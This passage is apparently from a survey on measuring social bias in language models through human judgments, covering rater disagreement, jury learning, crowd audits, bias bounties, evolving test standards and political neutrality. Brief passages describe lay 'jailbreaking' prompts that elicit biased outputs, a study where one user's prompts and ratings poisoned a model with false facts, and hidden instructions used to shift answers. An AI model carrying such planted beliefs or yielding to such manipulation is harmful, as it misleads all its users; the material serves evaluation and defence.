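| Spread of answers | 80.2% | 57.7% | 0.65 |
| Each rater, then averaged | 82.6% | 54.5% | 0.50 |

They conclude that better training can't solve the problem and that researchers should change how they collect labels, for example by using a graded scale of harm. But these accuracy figures measure agreement with the majority label, even on disputed posts. Suppose 60 percent of all potential raters would call a post hateful and 40 percent would call it offensive. Three raters picked at random would produce a hateful majority 65 percent of the time, so even a model that predicted this split exactly could match the majority label on only 65 percent of such posts. A large gap in accuracy between unanimous and disputed posts is therefore unavoidable.

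The third model also loses much of what it learned about individuals when it averages their predicted answers, as Muhumuza and colleagues acknowledge. The drop in confidence is more useful, because a tester can ask people to judge the texts for which the model's confidence is low.

A predicted spread of opinion still doesn't show who objects. In the example about Dalits, a perfect prediction would be that 19 percent of people object, the same as for a sentence that annoys a random 19 percent of the public.

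### Modelling each rater

A model can instead learn to predict what a particular person would say. In *PLURIHARMS*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) asked 100 people to rate the harmfulness of the same 150 requests to a chatbot on a scale from 0 to 100. They chose mostly borderline requests from more than 62,000 they had generated, which ranged from innocent to clearly harmful. The study covers harm in general, not social bias.

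They then gave GPT-4.1 a person's ratings of 100 requests and had it predict that person's ratings of the other 50. It was off by 19.6 points on average. When it received the average ratings of all 100 people instead, it was off by 25.4 points, about as much as with no ratings (26.3). With a written summary of the person's values, based on the same ratings, it was off by 23.3 points. Some of the improvement may come from learning how people use the scale. If someone rates everything 20 points higher than others do, a model can predict that person's ratings better without learning anything about their values.

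Oesterling and colleagues go further and try to recover the rules behind each rater's labels. A language model first records which of a long list of concepts each conversation contains, such as false claims presented as fact or a chatbot that changes the subject. A program then finds a short set of rules for each rater. Each rule is a combination of concepts, and a conversation counts as unsafe if any rule applies. For example, a rule might be "false claims presented as fact AND the chatbot changes the subject". The researchers compared raters' rules with those learned from the experts' labels and noticed that some raters were judging the user.

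In a test, the method recovered the difference between two artificial raters, one told to treat weapons as safe and the other told to treat drugs as safe. On two other datasets, the rules reproduced 71 to 83 percent of the labels given by five language models. Rules for real people are less certain, because each person in DICES labelled only 350 conversations. A rule may also describe a rater's choices without being the reason for them.

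The researchers also learned rules for demographic groups. Most groups had rules that picked out conversations the group considered unsafe but the overall majority considered safe. To include these views, Oesterling and colleagues suggest adding the rules of under-represented groups to the majority's. However, the rules can only mark a conversation as unsafe, so adding more of them can only increase the amount of text flagged. This method couldn't represent a group whose members want outsiders to stop flagging the way they talk to each other.

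### Choosing a jury

Jury learning also predicts each rater's answer, but lets the person who uses the system choose whose predicted answers count. It works as follows:

1. Gordon and colleagues trained a model on the comments, the ratings and each rater's characteristics, such as gender, race and political affiliation. The model learns what is typical of a group and how each member differs from it.
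2. The user assigns the 12 seats of a jury, for example six to women and six to men, or four to Black women.
3. The system draws 100 juries that fit this description from the people in the dataset. It predicts each juror's rating of a new comment, from 0 (not toxic) to 4, and averages the ratings within each jury.
4. The median of the 100 averages is the verdict, and a value of 1 or more counts as toxic. The user can also see how many of the juries would have decided differently.

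Applying this to the example about Dalits, with yes-or-no votes, shows how much the choice of jury matters. A jury with k Dalit members has, on average,

0.90k + 0.11(12 − k)

members who object. With one Dalit seat, roughly their share of the original 100 raters, about two of the 12 object. With six seats it's about six, and with seven it's nearly seven, a majority. The system can search for the smallest change in the jury that would reverse a verdict, which shows the user how much depends on this choice.

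On comments held out from training, the jury learning model's predictions of individual ratings were off by 0.61 points on average, compared with 0.90 for an ordinary classifier. The ordinary classifier's error was much larger for Black raters (1.12) than for Asian raters (0.83), and jury learning almost closed that gap (0.65 and 0.62). A version given the raters' groups, but not which individual gave each rating, had an error of 0.81, so group membership alone accounted for less than a third of the improvement and the rest came from learning about individuals.

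Gordon and colleagues also asked 18 moderators of online communities to design juries and could analyse 16 of the designs. Compared with the original raters, these juries had 2.9 times the share of non-White members and 31.5 times the share of non-binary members. They changed 13.6 percent of the ordinary classifier's decisions, mostly on comments that had divided the original raters more than usual. But the juries also used a different model from the ordinary classifier. A jury with the same make-up as the original raters would presumably have changed some decisions too, so the moderators' choices may account for only some of the changes.

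The method shows which jurors were chosen but doesn't settle who should choose them. Gordon and colleagues warn that a user could exclude a relevant group or choose racist jurors, and that a company could use its jury to avoid responsibility for its decisions. The jurors' judgments are also predicted, so the real people never see the new comment and can't discuss it or change their minds.

### Whether demographic data help

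Assigning seats by group makes sense only if the groups judge texts differently. Earlier studies reached mixed conclusions about whether a rater's demographic data help predict their judgements. Wang, Zhang and colleagues offered an explanation in *The Anatomy of Socio-Demographics in Pluralistic Offensiveness Modeling* (October 2026). They had language models predict whether individual people would find a text offensive, using DICES and two other datasets. Some versions received only the text, some also received the rater's demographic profile, and some were told to reason about how the profile might matter.

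The table gives average results for the nine models prompted without further training. Guessing gives a balanced accuracy of 50 percent, and a lower squared error is better.

| Prediction | Text only | With profile | With profile and reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual answers (balanced accuracy) | 58.7% | 58.9% | 58.8% |
| Share of a group that objects (squared error) | 0.263 | 0.230 | 0.235 |
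| Share of all raters who object (squared error) | 0.191 | 0.132 | 0.128 |
| Share of all raters, estimated directly (squared error) | 0.065 | 0.051 | 0.050 |

Profiles made almost no difference to predictions about individuals but improved predictions about groups and the whole population. Wang and colleagues explain this with the formula

expected squared error = model error + σ²/n,

where σ² is the variation between individuals that demographics can't explain and n is the number of people averaged. Suppose σ² is 0.21 and profiles reduce the model error from 0.05 to 0.03. For one person, the total falls from 0.26 to 0.24, an improvement of 8 percent. For the average of 80 people, it falls from about 0.053 to 0.033, an improvement of 38 percent, although the profiles are equally informative in both cases.

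The formula probably doesn't explain all of the improvement in the third row. A model that sees only the text tends to give the same yes or no for every rater, so its average is close to 0 or 1. If 30 percent of people find a post offensive and the model answers "no" for all of them, the squared error is 0.09. Profiles make the answers vary, which brings the average closer to the true share even if the model is wrong about who objects.

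The last row avoids this problem because the models stated the share directly. Profiles still helped, perhaps by prompting the models to account for differences between people. Without profiles, the models predicted that 37 percent of the texts would each draw objections from fewer than 10 percent of people. The actual figure was 17 percent, and with profiles the prediction fell to about 26 percent. Giving the models the wrong profiles would show whether the details matter or only the prompt to consider that people differ.

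Wang and colleagues also measured how much demographics could explain raters' disagreement about a text. No single characteristic explained more than 6.2 percent of it in any of the three datasets, or more than 1.7 percent in DICES. Two raters from the same group agreed at most 3.1 percentage points more often than two from different groups. Li and colleagues report a similarly low 2.3 percent for rater traits, including psychological ones, but that is a share of all the variation in their ratings, most of which comes from differences between the requests.

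Such averages can hide a large effect on a few texts. In the example about Dalits, group membership explains 36 percent of the variation in answers. If one text in 20 were like that and group membership explained none of the variation in the other 19, the average would be 1.8 percent. A tester who wants to know whether a group's opinions matter should therefore look separately at texts about that group.

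### Members of a group disagree too

Real groups can be much more divided than the one in the example, where nine of 10 Dalits agree. Chance and colleagues studied reclaimed slurs, which are insults that some members of the targeted group now use among themselves. They asked Black, LGBTQIA+ and female raters about 100 posts for each of three slurs (the n-word, an anti-gay slur and the b-word). Each rater saw posts with a slur aimed at their own community and decided, among other things, whether a moderation system should report each post as hate speech.

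They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement. Across all questions, alpha was 0.06 for the n-word, 0.15 for the anti-gay slur and 0.21 for the b-word. In interviews, the raters connected their judgements to their upbringing, their surroundings and their own history with the word.

Only six to nine people rated each slur, and the researchers recruited them through organisations for people who work in AI, so the figures don't describe these communities as a whole. The posts also came without information about the author or the conversation. Without outside raters, the study can't show whether members agree more with each other than with other people, but it does show that one or two members can't represent a group.

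It also shows that an outsider's standard can be too strict. Raters often wanted a post left alone if its author belonged to the group. For posts containing the n-word, Perspective API's scores differed from the share of raters who would report the post by an average of 0.14 when raters imagined an author from outside the group, and 0.42 when they imagined a Black author. One post that Perspective scored inaccurately paraphrased a song by the rapper Noname.

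### What 500 people wanted auditors to examine

If individual opinions vary this much, collecting more of them might help. Alexander, Li and colleagues tested part of this idea in *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents* (November 2026). They first generated hundreds of possible biases, then asked the public which ones most deserved review.

The researchers took everyday activities from the American Time Use Survey, which has 17 broad categories, and had GPT-5.4 write a situation with two reasonable options for each. GPT-5.4 also invented 20 people for each group and chose an option in the role of each person. Groups were defined by race (six groups), gender identity (three) or political position (five). The researchers measured a disparity as the highest group's rate of choosing an option minus the lowest group's rate.

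In one situation, a character with a painful rash could book a clinic appointment in an app or phone a nearby clinic. Eighteen of the 20 Asian characters used the app, while all 20 Native American characters phoned. In another situation, every non-binary character made their own name tag instead of taking a printed one. In almost half of the situations, all 20 members of at least one group made the same choice.

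The researchers tested 804 combinations of activity and characteristic, with up to three attempts at each, and kept 506 situations with a significant disparity. If there were no real differences, three attempts at the 5 percent level would produce about 115 disparities by chance, so most of the 506 are probably real. But as with CAB's search, the number doesn't show how common such disparities are.

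When two other models, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Qwen3.8-Max, played the same characters in 306 of the situations, the groups' preferences had a similar order in 93 and 94 percent of them. This is weaker confirmation than it sounds because GPT-5.4 had written the characters and had been instructed to describe how each person would approach the choice. The other models may have just followed those descriptions.

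The researchers then recruited 500 American adults online. Each person saw pairs of situations from the set of 306 and chose which should have priority for an AI-bias review. The first 199 people made 10 choices each and the other 301 made 20, for a total of 8,010 choices.

People agreed very little. When two people saw the same pair, they made the same choice 52.9 percent of the time, and chance would give 50. To combine the choices, the researchers used the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each situation a priority β such that

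P(i chosen over j) = e^βᵢ / (e^βᵢ + e^βⱼ).

Thirty-six situations had clearly higher priority than average, and 34 had clearly lower priority. Randomly shuffled choices produced 17 such situations on average, so there was a common pattern behind the disagreement.

Participants gave priority to situations with high stakes and to those in which a whole group made the same choice. The size of the disparity correlated with priority for political groups (0.26), but hardly at all for race (0.04) or gender identity (0.06). However, with 20 characters per group, a disparity had to be large to be significant, so participants rarely saw a small one. The type of activity explained only 6.4 percent of the variation in priority.

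The main evidence that people also cared about broad relevance is their written comments. One person chose a situation about meals over one about childcare because "not everyone has children, everyone eats".

### Whether more opinions give a better measurement

Collecting more choices makes the ranking more precise. If the agreement rate of 52.9 percent applied equally to every pair, each person would pick the more popular situation about 62 percent of the time, and a vote among 51 people would identify it about 96 percent of the time. But the more popular situation isn't necessarily the more harmful one. Adding people reduces random error, as in Wang and colleagues' formula, but doesn't correct a mistake that most of them share.

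The comments contain signs of such mistakes. The researchers analysed 451 explanations from 88 people. Although participants knew that the choices came from an AI, 24 of them wrote as if the results revealed traits of real groups. Eight people used stereotypes to defend a disparity, including one who wrote that men are usually less involved with children. Seven rejected a disparity because it contradicted a stereotype. In one situation, where a stranger tries the door handle, 16 of 20 female characters set off a siren, compared with 3 of 20 male characters. One participant objected that this made women look scared, and another thought it was just what a woman would do.

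These numbers are small, and comments written after a choice may not give the real reason for it. Still, the comments point to a serious problem for any system that learns from public opinion, because people may accept a biased portrayal when they share the bias. Situations about gender identity received the lowest priority overall, and the one about name tags ranked 276th of 306. Some participants found it believable that non-binary people would make their own name tags. The study can't show that this ranking is wrong because it has no independent measure of harm, but a tester who relied on it would probably never examine how the model portrays non-binary people.

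Supporters of public participation reply that ordinary users, especially those affected, notice harms that experts miss. Alexander and colleagues cite earlier research on users who uncovered harmful behaviour, and their own participants noticed problems in situations that an auditor of hiring or lending tools would never look at. One participant saw that the choices at a fishing tournament made Native Americans seem less sociable than Hispanic people. Raters in the study of reclaimed slurs also recognised lyrics and slang that an automated classifier had treated as attacks.

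The atlas study doesn't contradict this reply, because its participants ranked situations that a program had already found, and the researchers didn't specifically recruit members of the groups portrayed. Finding a harm requires much less agreement than ranking one. If one Dalit rater explains why a sentence is insulting, a tester can investigate it and look for similar ones, even if the other 99 people saw nothing wrong.

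## What a general framework for learning from opinions would require

Alexander and colleagues combined two parts of the system that Sheng and colleagues proposed in 2021: a program found possible biases, and people judged which ones mattered. A complete system would also have to turn those judgments into a test, repeat the test as models and opinions change, and get the results to people who can fix the model. Sheng and colleagues left the details open. One way to fill them in is a loop with six steps:

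1. Anyone can report an output that they consider biased, and the organisers also invite people from groups that send few reports.
2. The organisers check each report and turn it into a test item, with prompts for every group they want to compare.
3. Raters label a sample of models' answers, and the organisers update the scorer to match.
4. When raters disagree, the organisers apply a decision rule that they published in advance.
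5. They test each model and give its developer the results and the evidence behind them.
6. They collect new reports and repeat the process, keeping some old items unchanged.

Researchers and companies have tried most of these steps, but in separate projects.

### Finding people and showing them outputs

One way to attract reports is a bias bounty, which pays outsiders for finding bias. *The Current State of AI Bias Bounties* (Kucenko, Dennler and He, 2025) found five such programmes between 2021 and 2024, all run by US organisations. Four were open to the public, but most winners had technical backgrounds. A security professional won even the US Department of Defense's contest, which required no coding. He found that a chatbot discriminated against pregnant women and tended to assume that senior officers were men.

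People without technical training can find biases too. Penn State's *Lay intuition as effective at jailbreaking AI chatbots as technical methods* describes a contest in which 52 people submitted 75 prompts. Researchers reran the prompts on several models, and 53 of the prompts gave similarly biased results. The winning entry showed that models consistently rated a person with clear skin as more trustworthy than a person with acne. The organiser called the contest's findings "a completely fresh set of biases", although BBQ already had a category for physical appearance.

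The biases people find also depend on what a testing tool shows them. *WeAudit* (Deng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces a website where people test an image generator and can view the results of two prompts side by side. One participant saw nothing wrong with the images of "Pakistani people" until comparing them with those of "Indian people", which were of much better quality. The study's 45 students wrote 164 reports, 74 percent of which compared prompts. People who test generated text would need the same side-by-side view.

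The website also pointed out neglected topics, but 37 percent of the students' tags for affected groups were about race and 32 percent were about gender. Open reporting may therefore reproduce the narrow coverage of published research. One developer the researchers interviewed suggested paying a bonus for reports on topics that nobody had covered.

### Turning a report into a test item

*Dynabench* (Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues, 2021) came close to the continuous part of the proposal. On this platform, people tried to write examples that a model would misclassify, and other people checked them. For hate speech, trained analysts did this in four rounds, and the researchers retrained the classifier after each one. The rounds produced 41,255 examples, 44 percent of which fooled the model. The final classifier scored 94 percent on a separate set of diagnostic tests.

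People can mark a hate-speech classifier's answer right or wrong. For generated text, Kiela and colleagues could only suggest asking people whether an output was good enough, and they said the problem needed more research. People trying to fool a model also look for unusual cases, and *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (2023) warns that adding many such examples can overemphasise rare events.

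Before accepting a report about generated text as a test item, the organisers have to rerun the prompt for each group and find out what the reporter objected to. On the WeAudit form, people describe what they noticed, whom it could harm and why, and what a better output would look like. Dozens of reports were still hard to interpret, perhaps because the form had no question about where someone might use the image.

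Deng and colleagues then asked 84 people recruited online whether they could understand why each reporter saw harm. On average, about 80 percent could. But in a few cases, all the researchers understood the harm and most of the recruits didn't. The researchers suspect that these reporters belonged to groups with few members among the recruits. If organisers drop every report that fails such a vote, they may lose reports that most people would never have written. It would be safer to reject a report only if the difference doesn't recur or the reporter can't explain the objection.

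### Updating the scorer

*Wikibench* (Kuo, Kim and colleagues, 2024) let a community write its own test for software that flags damaging edits to Wikipedia. Twelve Wikipedia editors labelled 757 edits. Each editor gave a personal label, which they could mark as low confidence, and then the editors discussed the edit and agreed on a main label. The system kept the personal labels. The researchers took it as a real difference of opinion when editors were confident in their conflicting labels, as they were about one edit that split a link in two, but thought the edit was probably ambiguous when confidence was low. The editors also rewrote the definitions of the labels as they worked.

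The new labels changed which of two models looked better. The older model, ORES, scored 0.84 and its intended replacement scored 0.79, where the score is the chance that a model ranks a random damaging edit above a random harmless one. The developers had found that the replacement did better when they used records of which edits people had undone. But people undo edits for many reasons, and in one case a vandal had repeatedly undone an edit that removed vandalism. The comparison using the new labels may favour ORES, because its developers trained it on labels from Wikipedia editors.

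In a bias test, the organisers would use new labels to revise the judge model's instructions or retrain a classifier, perhaps one that predicts each rater's answer. After each update, they would have to recheck the scorer's error rates for each group.

AI can help people find problems, but it can also influence their judgments. In *Who Does What in AI Auditing?*, Park, Barreto and colleagues (2026) had 71 people test a shopping assistant with and without AI help. The help raised the average success rate at provoking a failure from 4.0 to 14.2 percent, but participants often accepted the AI's verdicts and draft reports with few changes. If those reports were used as human opinions to train a scorer, it would partly learn the AI's opinions instead. Organisers can reduce this risk by recording each person's own judgment before showing the AI's.

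### Getting developers to act

Developers need more than a score. The four practitioners whom Park and colleagues interviewed wanted to know what the testers had covered, how to reproduce each failure and whether it still occurred after a fix. Several of the ten practitioners who reviewed the WeAudit reports said that users' expressions of surprise would help them decide what to fix first, partly because a surprising output might attract media attention. If developers set priorities this way, they would fix biases that surprise many people before ones that only a small group notices.

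Both studies asked developers what they would find useful, but neither shows that a report led to a fix. Twitter's was the only one of the five bounties in which a company tested its own AI tool, and Twitter had already partly withdrawn that tool. Kucenko and colleagues list reasons for companies to hold back, including bad publicity and the risk of having to rebuild or abandon a model. They also describe a workshop where queer participants argued that the affected communities should own the bounties, because a company that runs its own has a conflict of interest. An independent organiser could publish results that a company would prefer to keep private, but couldn't make the company change its model.

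### Feedback from people the system already serves

Sheng and colleagues warned in 2021 that people who can't get what they need from a system stop using it, so its developers receive less feedback from them. *Whose Facts Count?* (2026) illustrates how unequal chatbot feedback can be, using 600 conversations from Arena, a website whose visitors compare chatbots and vote for the better one. English accounted for 76.3 percent of the sample, compared with an estimated 25.9 percent of internet users. Only one conversation was in Hindi, though about 29 would be expected from Hindi's share of internet users.

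Some Hindi speakers presumably wrote in English, so language isn't an exact measure of who took part. But weighting can't fix the gap. Counting the Hindi conversation 29 times would make the totals look representative, yet all 29 copies would contain the same person's requests.

*Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* (2018) simulated how such a gap can grow. Two groups of equal size used a classifier that was about equally accurate for both, and users were more likely to leave if it served them badly. By chance, one group lost slightly more people. The next version fitted the larger group better, which drove away more of the smaller group. After 500 rounds, almost nobody from the smaller group was left.

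*Causal Modeling for Fairness in Dynamical Systems* (2019) points out that overall accuracy may improve as the badly served group shrinks. An average can therefore hide worsening results for that group. Suppose 900 users in group A get biased answers 10 percent of the time and 100 users in group B get them 30 percent of the time. The overall rate is 12 percent. Later, A has 980 users and a rate of 9 percent, while B has 20 users and a rate of 50 percent. The overall rate has fallen to 9.8 percent, although the system has become much worse for B.

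*Group Retention when Using Machine Learning in Sequential Decision Making* (2019) finds that to stop people leaving a system, a fairness rule has to match their reason for leaving. If they leave because of errors, equalising error rates can keep both groups in the system, but equalising something else may not.

These are simulations, and real users who are treated badly may complain before they leave. But complaints are useful only if people know where to send them and expect a response. A framework for measuring bias therefore has to recruit people who don't use the system, pay them, and record how many members of each group took part.

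### Organised groups and leaked items

An open system also attracts people who want to influence the result. Suppose 24 of 40 people (60 percent) judge an output to be biased. If a campaign adds ten votes for "not biased", the share falls to 48 percent and the majority verdict changes. A campaign could also flood the organisers with reports to get a fair model condemned.

The risk is greater if a model learns directly from the votes. Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) found in *LLM Hypnosis* that one ordinary user's prompts and ratings could teach a model false facts that then affected all users. *Keeping up with dynamic attackers* (2025) warns that manipulated feedback could also make a model favour particular demographic groups or political organisations.

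Reporting can stay open if the organisers choose the judges at random. If 100,000 accounts are registered and a campaign controls 1,000 of them, a random panel of 50 will include an average of 0.5 accounts controlled by the campaign. The campaign may create more accounts, though, so the organisers would have to verify identities, and some people would then be afraid to take part. Kucenko and colleagues note that stricter entry rules, which a company might use to keep out weak reports, could also exclude people who understand the harm but can't code.

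Other researchers need the test items to check a result, but once the items are published, developers can train on them, either deliberately or by accident when they collect text from the web. Dynabench released its examples partly so that people could train better models on them. A model trained on published items may learn to pass them without becoming less biased elsewhere.

The organisers can guard against this by writing twice as many items as they need and keeping a random half private. Suppose last year's model gave biased answers to 12 percent of the items in each half, and this year's model does so on 9 percent of the published items and 13 percent of the private ones. With 1,000 items in each half, chance is unlikely to explain that 4-point difference, so the apparent improvement on the published items probably comes from training on them. Testing a model over the internet sends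 the private items to its provider, so the organisers would need an agreement that the provider won't keep them, or a supply of new ones.

### Telling a changed model from a changed standard

A system that keeps learning will eventually change what it counts as biased. Raters may start to object to a phrase they used to accept, or the organisers may clarify a definition. New reports also add new topics. The model, the standard and the items can therefore all change between two published scores.

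Suppose the organisers test a model in 2026, test its successor in 2027, and publish biased-answer rates of 12 percent and 22 percent. To find out what changed, they keep a frozen set of items and save the old answers, so that they can apply both standards to both models:

| Items and standard | 2026 model | 2027 model |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen items, 2026 standard | 12% | 9% |
| Frozen items, 2027 standard | 18% | 14% |
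| New items, 2027 standard | Not tested | 22% |

The first row shows that the new model does 3 points better than the old one on the same items under the old standard. Applying the stricter standard to the new model's answers adds 5 points, and switching to the new items adds another 8. The result is the published increase of 10 points (−3 + 5 + 8), which makes bias seem to have almost doubled despite the new model's improvement on the old test.

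The size of each part depends slightly on the order of the calculation. Under the 2027 standard, the model improved by 4 points instead of 3. The organisers should report both figures, because the same change could look like an improvement under one standard and a decline under the other.

The organisers also need to preserve the 2026 scorer, which is easiest if it is an open model stored on their own computers. Raters can't go back to their earlier opinions, but the organisers can save the old instructions and a large set of labelled examples.

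Kiela and colleagues recommend testing new models on all earlier rounds as well as on fixed test sets, and suggest that recent rounds might count for more. Combining the rounds and the fixed sets into one weighted score would again mix changes in the model with changes in the items, so they need separate scores. A fixed set will gradually become less useful as language changes and new insults appear. Before replacing it, the organisers should test the same models on the old and new sets so that people can still compare earlier results with later ones.

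### Who decides when people conflict

In some settings, a computer can check a participant's claim of bias. Kucenko and colleagues describe a bounty system by Globus-Harris and co-authors for models that make predictions. A participant identifies a group for which the model does badly and submits a better model for that group. The system tests the fix on held-out data and combines the two models without reducing overall accuracy. But this requires data with correct answers, and people often disagree about the correct answer for biased text.

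The organisers then need a decision rule. Under majority rule, a text counts as biased if most raters object. Under a veto, it also counts as biased if most raters from the affected group object. A third option is to publish a separate score for each group. The table applies these rules to the earlier example of 100 raters, 10 of them Dalits, and adds a second text.

| Text | Dalits who object | Others who object | Majority rule | Veto | Separate scores |
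|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A chatbot's sentence about Dalits | 9 of 10 | 10 of 90 | Not biased | Biased | 90% / 11% |
| A joke that Dalits tell about themselves | 2 of 10 | 60 of 90 | Biased | Biased | 20% / 67% |

The veto corrects the verdict on the first text but not the second, because it can only add objections. Letting the affected group make the final decision would solve that, but members of a group often disagree. A small panel may also misrepresent its group's opinion. If 30 percent of a group objects to a text, a panel of ten randomly chosen members still has a 5 percent chance of including at least six who object, which would trigger the veto.

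A veto also requires organisers to know who belongs to which group. Participants in the queer workshop feared that a bounty could reveal someone's sexual orientation against their will. A less intrusive option is the box on the WeAudit form that reporters can tick if a report is relevant to their own identity, but anyone who wants to influence the result can tick it.

Separate scores preserve the most information. Alexander and colleagues recommend keeping conflicting interpretations alongside a ranking and using the ranking only to guide further investigation. In their study, 31 cases drew opposing interpretations, which a single priority score would hide. The groups may also want different scorers. In *Mod-Guide* (2026), people from an ethnic majority and from Indigenous minorities tended to prefer different instructions for a moderation system, but this is weak evidence because the study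 had only 15 participants.

Someone must still decide how to use the separate scores. A company could set a limit for each group, for instance that no more than 5 percent of answers may draw objections from most of that group's raters. This works like a veto, but the company has to publish the limit and can't hide a group's objections in an average.

### The test case of political neutrality

Political bias is a hard case for these rules because people on both sides see themselves as the affected group. In July 2025, a US executive order told federal agencies to buy only language models that follow the principles of truth-seeking and "ideological neutrality". Under the order, developers must not deliberately build partisan judgments into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can easily see them. OpenAI and Anthropic published their own tests later that year. OpenAI's test checks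 for several faults, such as stating political opinions as the model's own or covering only one side. Anthropic's test sends the model matching requests from opposing political positions and compares how well the model helps with each.

A model can satisfy one of these definitions and fail another. If it writes better essays for one party than for the other, it fails a test of equal help. But it breaks the rule in the executive order only if the developer did this on purpose, which the essays can't show. Balance can also conflict with accuracy. A model that gave equal space to both sides of the question "Do vaccines cause autism?" would mislead the person asking.

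A vote might not settle which definition to use. Suppose people have to choose between equal help, equal coverage and accuracy, and that they divide into three equally large camps:

| Camp | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Equal help | Equal coverage | Accuracy |
| 2 | Equal coverage | Accuracy | Equal help |
| 3 | Accuracy | Equal help | Equal coverage |

Two-thirds of the group prefer equal help to equal coverage, two-thirds prefer equal coverage to accuracy, and two-thirds prefer accuracy to equal help. Social choice theory, the study of how to combine individual preferences into a group decision, calls this cycle Condorcet's paradox. Whoever sets the order of the votes can determine the winner. Accuracy wins if the first vote is between help and coverage, while help wins if the first vote is between coverage and accuracy, because the winner of the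 first vote always loses to the remaining option.

The choice of raters matters as much. In Alexander and colleagues' study, 45 percent of the participants were liberal and 23 percent were conservative. Suppose 80 percent of conservatives, 20 percent of liberals and 40 percent of everyone else object to a text. In a sample like theirs, 40 percent would object, so a majority vote would label the text "not biased". If the liberal and conservative rates were swapped for a second text, 53 percent would object and the vote would label it "biased". With equal numbers of liberals and conservatives, the two texts would get the same result. Letting either side veto a text would rule out both, and could leave a model unable to discuss politics.

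Kröger and Barkett (2025), in *Don't Change My View*, test whether a model's answers have changed, without defining neutrality. They ask the same questions in two periods, convert each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning, and average the lists for each period. They then shuffle the answers between the periods many times, recomputing the averages each time. If the two real averages are less alike than almost all the shuffled pairs, the answers have probably changed.

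They tested this by adding hidden instructions, such as telling the model to answer as a believing Christian. With GPT-4o, the method detected 73 of 77 religious changes and raised one false alarm in 23 unchanged cases. It also detected all 62 changes that told the model to believe a political conspiracy theory. But the unchanged cases used identical instructions, so these results don't show whether a harmless change, such as a request for shorter answers, would also raise an alarm. The method also can't tell whether the original answers were neutral. It is a good way to notice changes that people should examine, but they would need a definition of neutrality to judge those changes.

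Separate scores seem the most workable way to judge bias. A report could give the share of liberals, conservatives and others who object to the answers, along with measures of accuracy and equal help. A government and a company could then apply different definitions of bias to the same results, and anyone could see where they disagree.

### One framework or a test for each use

The main argument against a general framework is that bias depends on what people use a model for. AI Forensics' *On-Device Foundational Biases* (2026) tested Apple's text-summarising software on 200 generated news stories. The summaries mentioned the main character's ethnicity 53 percent of the time when the character was White, 64 percent when Black, and over 80 percent when Hispanic or Asian. A test that asks a chatbot for stories or advice could easily miss this, because the bias lies in which details the software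 keeps.

Kuo and colleagues make a similar argument about communities. A comment that breaks the rules of one online forum may be acceptable in another, so a single set of labels can mislead about how well a model will work in either. The experiments on longer text support this view, since the models' rankings differed even among three realistic writing tasks. A framework that combined everything into one bias score would hide such differences, and companies could advertise the score for products that nobody had tested.

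This is a strong reason to reject a universal score, but it also has a cost if every tester works alone. Each would have to find raters, check a scorer and decide how to handle disagreement, and readers would have trouble comparing the results. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) says that the standardised data needed to track progress on fairness over time doesn't exist. Tests can differ and still keep the same records:

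- the model version, settings, prompts and complete answers;
- the definition of bias, the scorer and its error rates for each group;
- every rater's label, with whatever information about their background they agreed to share;
- how the organisers recruited people and which groups they failed to reach;
- separate results for each group, and for frozen and new items.

Reporting every group separately would prevent the common mistake of judging a system fair after comparing only some groups. *Beyond the Binary Gender Bias in LLM Evaluated Insurance Claims* (2026) had six models assess claims. When the models had full information, none treated men and women significantly differently, and almost all the bias it found involved non-binary claimants and those whose gender was not specified. A company that compared only men and women under those conditions could have called its system fair. A shared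 reporting format would at least show that the company hadn't tested other groups.

A bank and a children's storytelling app could both use this format with different prompts, raters and limits. They could also share methods for recruiting people, checking scorers and separating a change in the model from a change in the standard. But the bank would still have to test its own loan decisions, because it could infer almost nothing about them from a good result on the storytelling app.
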